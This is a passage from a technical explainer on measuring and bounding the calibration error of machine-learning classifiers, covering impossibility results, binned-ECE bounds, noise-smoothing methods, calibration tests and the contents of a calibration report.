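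The proof compares a population on which the model is perfectly calibrated with a second population of a trillion cases drawn at random from the first. No two cases in the second population have exactly the same confidence, so each confidence value has only one outcome, and the model's accuracy there is either 0 or 1. The true calibration error in the second population is therefore about 0.18. An evaluator with 10,000 test cases could distinguish the two populations only if the same case came up twice, and the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000. A method that is valid for the second population must therefore give a bound of about 0.18 for the first too.

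The same argument limits ordinary estimates. If a model's outputs cover a small range around *c*, the squared error is close to 0 in the first population and close to *c*(1 − *c*) in the second. An estimator gives nearly the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them by at least half the difference. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* states the result as

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \bigl\lvert \mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] - \text{true squared error} \bigr\rvert \;\ge\; \frac{c(1-c)}{2}$$

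When *c* is 0.5, this is the 0.125 mentioned earlier, and when *c* is 0.9, it is 0.045. The test-set size does not appear in the formula.

Assuming only that the calibration curve is continuous doesn't help. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, consider tests that wrongly reject a calibrated model at most 5% of the time. Under this assumption, such a test detects a calibration error of 0.1 at most 5% of the time in the worst case, whatever the sample size. This is no better than rejecting 5% of models at random. The difficult curves swing between overconfidence and underconfidence too rapidly for the test data to resolve.

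For any fixed model, rankECE converges to the true calibration error as the test set grows. But the evaluator doesn't know how much data is enough, because for any amount, there is a calibration curve that oscillates too fast for the error to be detected.

### Do trained models have such curves?

In the trillion-case population, the model might always be right at a confidence of 0.9000001 and always wrong at 0.9000002. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

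Lee and colleagues tentatively argue for smooth curves. Neural networks are usually smooth functions of their inputs, and in a dataset like ImageNet the picture nearly determines the label. If the pictures in each class also form regions with fairly regular boundaries, accuracy should change gradually with confidence. They call the condition on boundaries essentially unverifiable. They expect smoothness to fail for some other models, such as decision trees trained on discrete features, and warn that more complex networks can represent more irregular functions.

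Experiments can rule out coarse oscillations but can't detect very fine ones. Very fine oscillations would also matter less for most decisions, because opposite errors above the threshold would cancel out in the total number of failures. Many operators therefore don't need the guarantee that the theorem rules out.

### What can a test set guarantee without assumptions?

For binned ECE, an upper bound is easy to calculate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the evaluator fixes the bins in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

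$$\text{population binned ECE} \;\le\; \text{measured binned ECE} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on a model's ECE is the measured value plus 0.024 with 10,000 test cases, or plus 0.0024 with a million. This margin doesn't depend on the number of bins, because the noise from extra bins already raises the measured value. A developer can therefore show that a model's 15-bin ECE is low, but this doesn't limit the errors that cancel out within each bin.

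The same bound covers the true L1 error if every possible output has its own bin, as can be arranged for language models that output only a few round numbers. Histogram binning also guarantees that, with *K* bins and *n* recalibration cases, the expected true L1 error afterwards is at most √(*K*/(2*n*)), or 0.027 for 15 bins and 10,000 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that temperature scaling cannot have a similar guarantee, because it never maps two different confidences to the same value. However, histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same confidence, so the operator can no longer tell the safer cases from the riskier ones.

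Counting the failures above a known threshold requires no assumption about the curve either, and it works even for very low failure rates. If 30,000 independent test cases above the threshold contain no failures, the failure rate there is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. By the formula above, reducing the margin for binned ECE to 0.0001 would take about 600 million cases.

A developer who doesn't know the threshold can use the cutoff calibration error instead. Rossellini and colleagues prove that its measured value is within (20 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√*n* of the true one, again without assumptions. This margin is 0.22 with 10,000 cases and still 0.022 with a million, so counting is much more precise when the threshold is known.

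Some measures, such as the distance from calibration (which smoothed ECE tracks), are easy to bound but offer little protection. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75% of cases. The model states slightly less than 75% whenever the event will happen and slightly more than 75% whenever it won't. Changing every forecast to 75% would calibrate the model, so its distance from calibration is tiny. But a user who acts only on forecasts of at least 75% makes the wrong choice every time.

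### Bounds that assume a limited amount of variation

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, propose two ways to bound the true L1 error of a two-class model. The first assumes a limit on the total variation of the curve of accuracy against confidence, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the total variation is at most 1. They consider this condition reasonable because training teaches a classifier to give higher scores to positive cases, but they acknowledge that no finite sample can verify it. The method still works if the curve dips slightly, since a curve that drops by 0.05 once and otherwise rises has a total variation of at most 1.1.

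The method has four steps:

1. Split the test data into two parts and sort the first part by confidence.
2. Fit a curve made of flat pieces to the outcomes in the first part.
3. In the second part, calculate the average distance between the stated confidences and the fitted curve.
4. Add margins for the sampling error in that average and for the possible distance between the fitted curve and the true one.

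The second step uses total variation denoising. With outcomes *y*<sub>i</sub> in order of confidence, it chooses the fitted values *v*<sub>i</sub> that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lvert v_{i+1} - v_i\rvert$$

The first term keeps the curve close to the outcomes, and the second penalizes jumps. The flat pieces act like bins with edges chosen by the data. For a total variation of at most *V*, the largest margin in the fourth step is approximately

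$$\sqrt{V}\left(\frac{2\log(4n/\delta_1)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

where δ₁ is the share of the allowed risk assigned to this margin. It shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 16 times as much data.

The same assumption also gives a simple bound for ordinary equal-mass bins. Cancellation can remove at most half of the range of the calibration gap within a bin. That range is no larger than the bin's width plus the curve's variation inside it, and over all the bins these add up to at most 2 when *V* is 1. Each of *B* equal-mass bins has a weight of 1/*B*, so cancellation hides at most 1/*B* in total. Adding the earlier margin gives

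$$\text{true L1 error} \;\le\; \text{measured binned ECE} + \frac{1}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The evaluator has to choose the bin edges on separate data. If the bins don't hold exactly equal shares of the cases, the largest share replaces 1/*B*.

The table compares the two approaches for a perfectly calibrated model with confidences around 0.9, at 95% confidence and with *V* = 1. The denoising column includes only the margins for the fitted curve, so the full bound would be somewhat higher.

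| Cases | Denoising margins | Bound with 15 equal-mass bins | Bound with more equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.058 (100 bins) |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.077 | 0.023 (200 bins) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.070 | 0.010 (400 bins) |
| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.068 | 0.004 (900 bins) |

With 15 bins, the bound never falls below 0.067, however many cases the evaluator collects, but with 400 bins and a million cases it falls to 0.010. A large test set can therefore give a tight bound on the true error if the evaluator uses enough bins and accepts the assumption about the curve.

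### Adding noise to make the curve smooth

The second method from Ciosek and colleagues doesn't assume that the original curve is smooth. Instead, it changes the model by adding a little random noise to every output. If the original confidence is *s*₀, the new confidence *s* is a random draw from the range 0 to 1 with density proportional to

$$\operatorname{sech}\!\left(\frac{s - s_0}{h}\right) = \frac{2}{e^{(s-s_0)/h} + e^{-(s-s_0)/h}}$$

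where *h* sets the amount of noise. After this change, predictions at two nearby confidences come from nearly the same mixture of original predictions, so their accuracies must be similar. The researchers prove that the new curve's slope is at most 1/(2*h*), whatever the original curve looked like. They then estimate the curve by averaging nearby outcomes and use the slope limit to calculate how far the estimate could be from the truth.

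They recommend the largest *h* that doesn't noticeably worsen the model's AUROC. After they adapted the training to the noise, an *h* of 1/64 barely lowered AUROC on film reviews, spam detection and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Each test set had only 500 examples, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

An *h* of 1/64 allows a slope of up to 32, compared with the limit of 2 in the earlier smoothness assumption. With a curve that steep, equal-width bins would have to be about 0.0006 wide to keep the hidden error below 0.01. This helps explain why the method needs so much data.

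In simulations with four known curves, the noise method gave the tightest bounds of the three methods with guarantees. Its bound came within about 0.02 of the true error with around ten million cases. Ordinary ECE was very competitive on three of the curves, but on the fourth its error was large and did not shrink as the test set grew.

The noise method also gave the lowest upper bounds on four real datasets, although the true errors on those datasets are unknown. The paper gives sizes for three of the test sets, which had between 500,000 and 3.8 million cases, fewer than the ten million needed for a tight bound. The margin shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

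Ciosek and colleagues advise evaluators to add noise if possible and otherwise to assume bounded variation. They consider the problem intractable in practice without one or the other.

The first piece of advice has a serious drawback for safety-critical systems. The bound applies only to the noisy model, so the operator has to use the noisy confidences. With *h* at 1/64, the noise typically moves a confidence by about 0.02. A prediction at 0.9999 would drop to about 0.98 on average, and only about 4% of such predictions would stay above 0.999. AUROC could remain high, but a system that acts without human review only when confidence is above 0.999 would send nearly all of these cases to a person.

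### What does passing a calibration test mean?

Another approach is to test whether a model is perfectly calibrated. The test rejects the model if the measured error is larger than chance could produce with a true error of 0. T-Cal, the test from Lee and colleagues, does this with several numbers of bins and corrects each result for noise. In simulations with an oscillating curve, it detected errors that two other tests missed, one with fixed bins and one based on the calibration slope and intercept.

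The researchers then tested image classifiers after several kinds of recalibration. The table shows some of their results, with ECE calculated from 15 equal-width bins:

| Network and dataset | Recalibration | Test images | ECE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | isotonic regression | 8,000 | 1.76% | passed |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | polynomial scaling | 8,000 | 1.69% | rejected |
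| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | Platt scaling | 8,000 | 1.84% | passed |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Platt scaling | 40,000 | 1.41% | rejected |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | polynomial scaling | 40,000 | 0.62% | passed |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | isotonic regression | 40,000 | 0.63% | rejected |

The three Platt-scaled networks tested on CIFAR-100 all passed, with ECEs between 1.34% and 1.84%, while the three tested on ImageNet all failed with similar ECEs, between 1.41% and 1.90%. The networks and images were different, but the size of the test set probably explains much of the difference in results. With confidences around 0.7 and 15 equal-mass bins, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 1.6% on 8,000 images and 0.7% on 40,000.

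Passing a calibration test means only that the test found no clear evidence of miscalibration. Suppose a model's confidences are close to 0.9 and it is overconfident by 0.005 everywhere. A simple test that compares mean confidence with accuracy would pass it about 60% of the time with 10,000 cases. A model overconfident by only 0.001 would fail the same test about 90% of the time with a million cases. The worse model is more likely to pass because its test set is smaller.

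A test that must also detect fine oscillations can miss much larger errors when the test set is small. With 10,000 test cases and confidences around 0.9, the rankECE test rejects when the estimated squared error exceeds about 0.0015, so a model with a true L2 error of 0.038 would pass about half the time.

Testing every class probability is harder still. According to Lee and colleagues, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect is proportional to

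$$n^{-2s/(4s+K-1)}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and *s* describes the smoothness of the curve. If *s* is 1, a hundred times as much data makes the detectable error about six times smaller for two classes, but only about half as large for ten.

For a safety claim, the developer should have to reject the opposite hypothesis, that the error is above an agreed limit, which requires an upper bound below that limit. Passing is then harder with a small test set, and a model no longer fails on a large one because of a trivial error. Rossellini and colleagues describe such a test for the cutoff error. Their test accepts a model only if the measured value is below the limit by the full statistical margin.

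### What should a calibration report contain?

A useful report would give ECE for several numbers of bins, a confidence interval, an upper bound with its assumptions and the gap above the operating threshold. It would also state how much error to expect from noise alone. These would be typical results for the earlier model with confidences of 0.94 and 0.98, tested on 100,000 cases:

| Item | Result |
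|---|---|
| Binned ECE with 15, 30 and 100 equal-width bins | 0.0005, 0.020, 0.020 |
| ECE from noise alone, for a perfectly calibrated model | 0.0005 to 0.0007 |
| 95% interval for the L1 error, with separate bins for the two confidences | 0.019 to 0.021 |
| 95% upper bound on the true L1 error | 0.028, with no assumption about the curve |
| Errors above the threshold of 0.97 | 2,000 in 50,000 cases, when the stated confidence implies 1,000 |
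| 95% interval for the error rate above the threshold | 3.8% to 4.2%, when the stated confidence implies 2% |

The jump from 0.0005 to 0.020 is far too large to be noise, so it reveals error that the 15 bins hid. The upper bound needs no assumption here because the model has only two confidence values. For a model with continuous outputs, the developer would have to state an assumption, such as that the calibration curve never falls, and add the corresponding margin. With 100 equal-mass bins, the margin for that assumption is 0.01.

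The interval and the upper bound also depend on the test cases being independent draws from the population the model will serve. The developer should therefore say where the cases came from, and the operator should repeat the count above the threshold after deployment.
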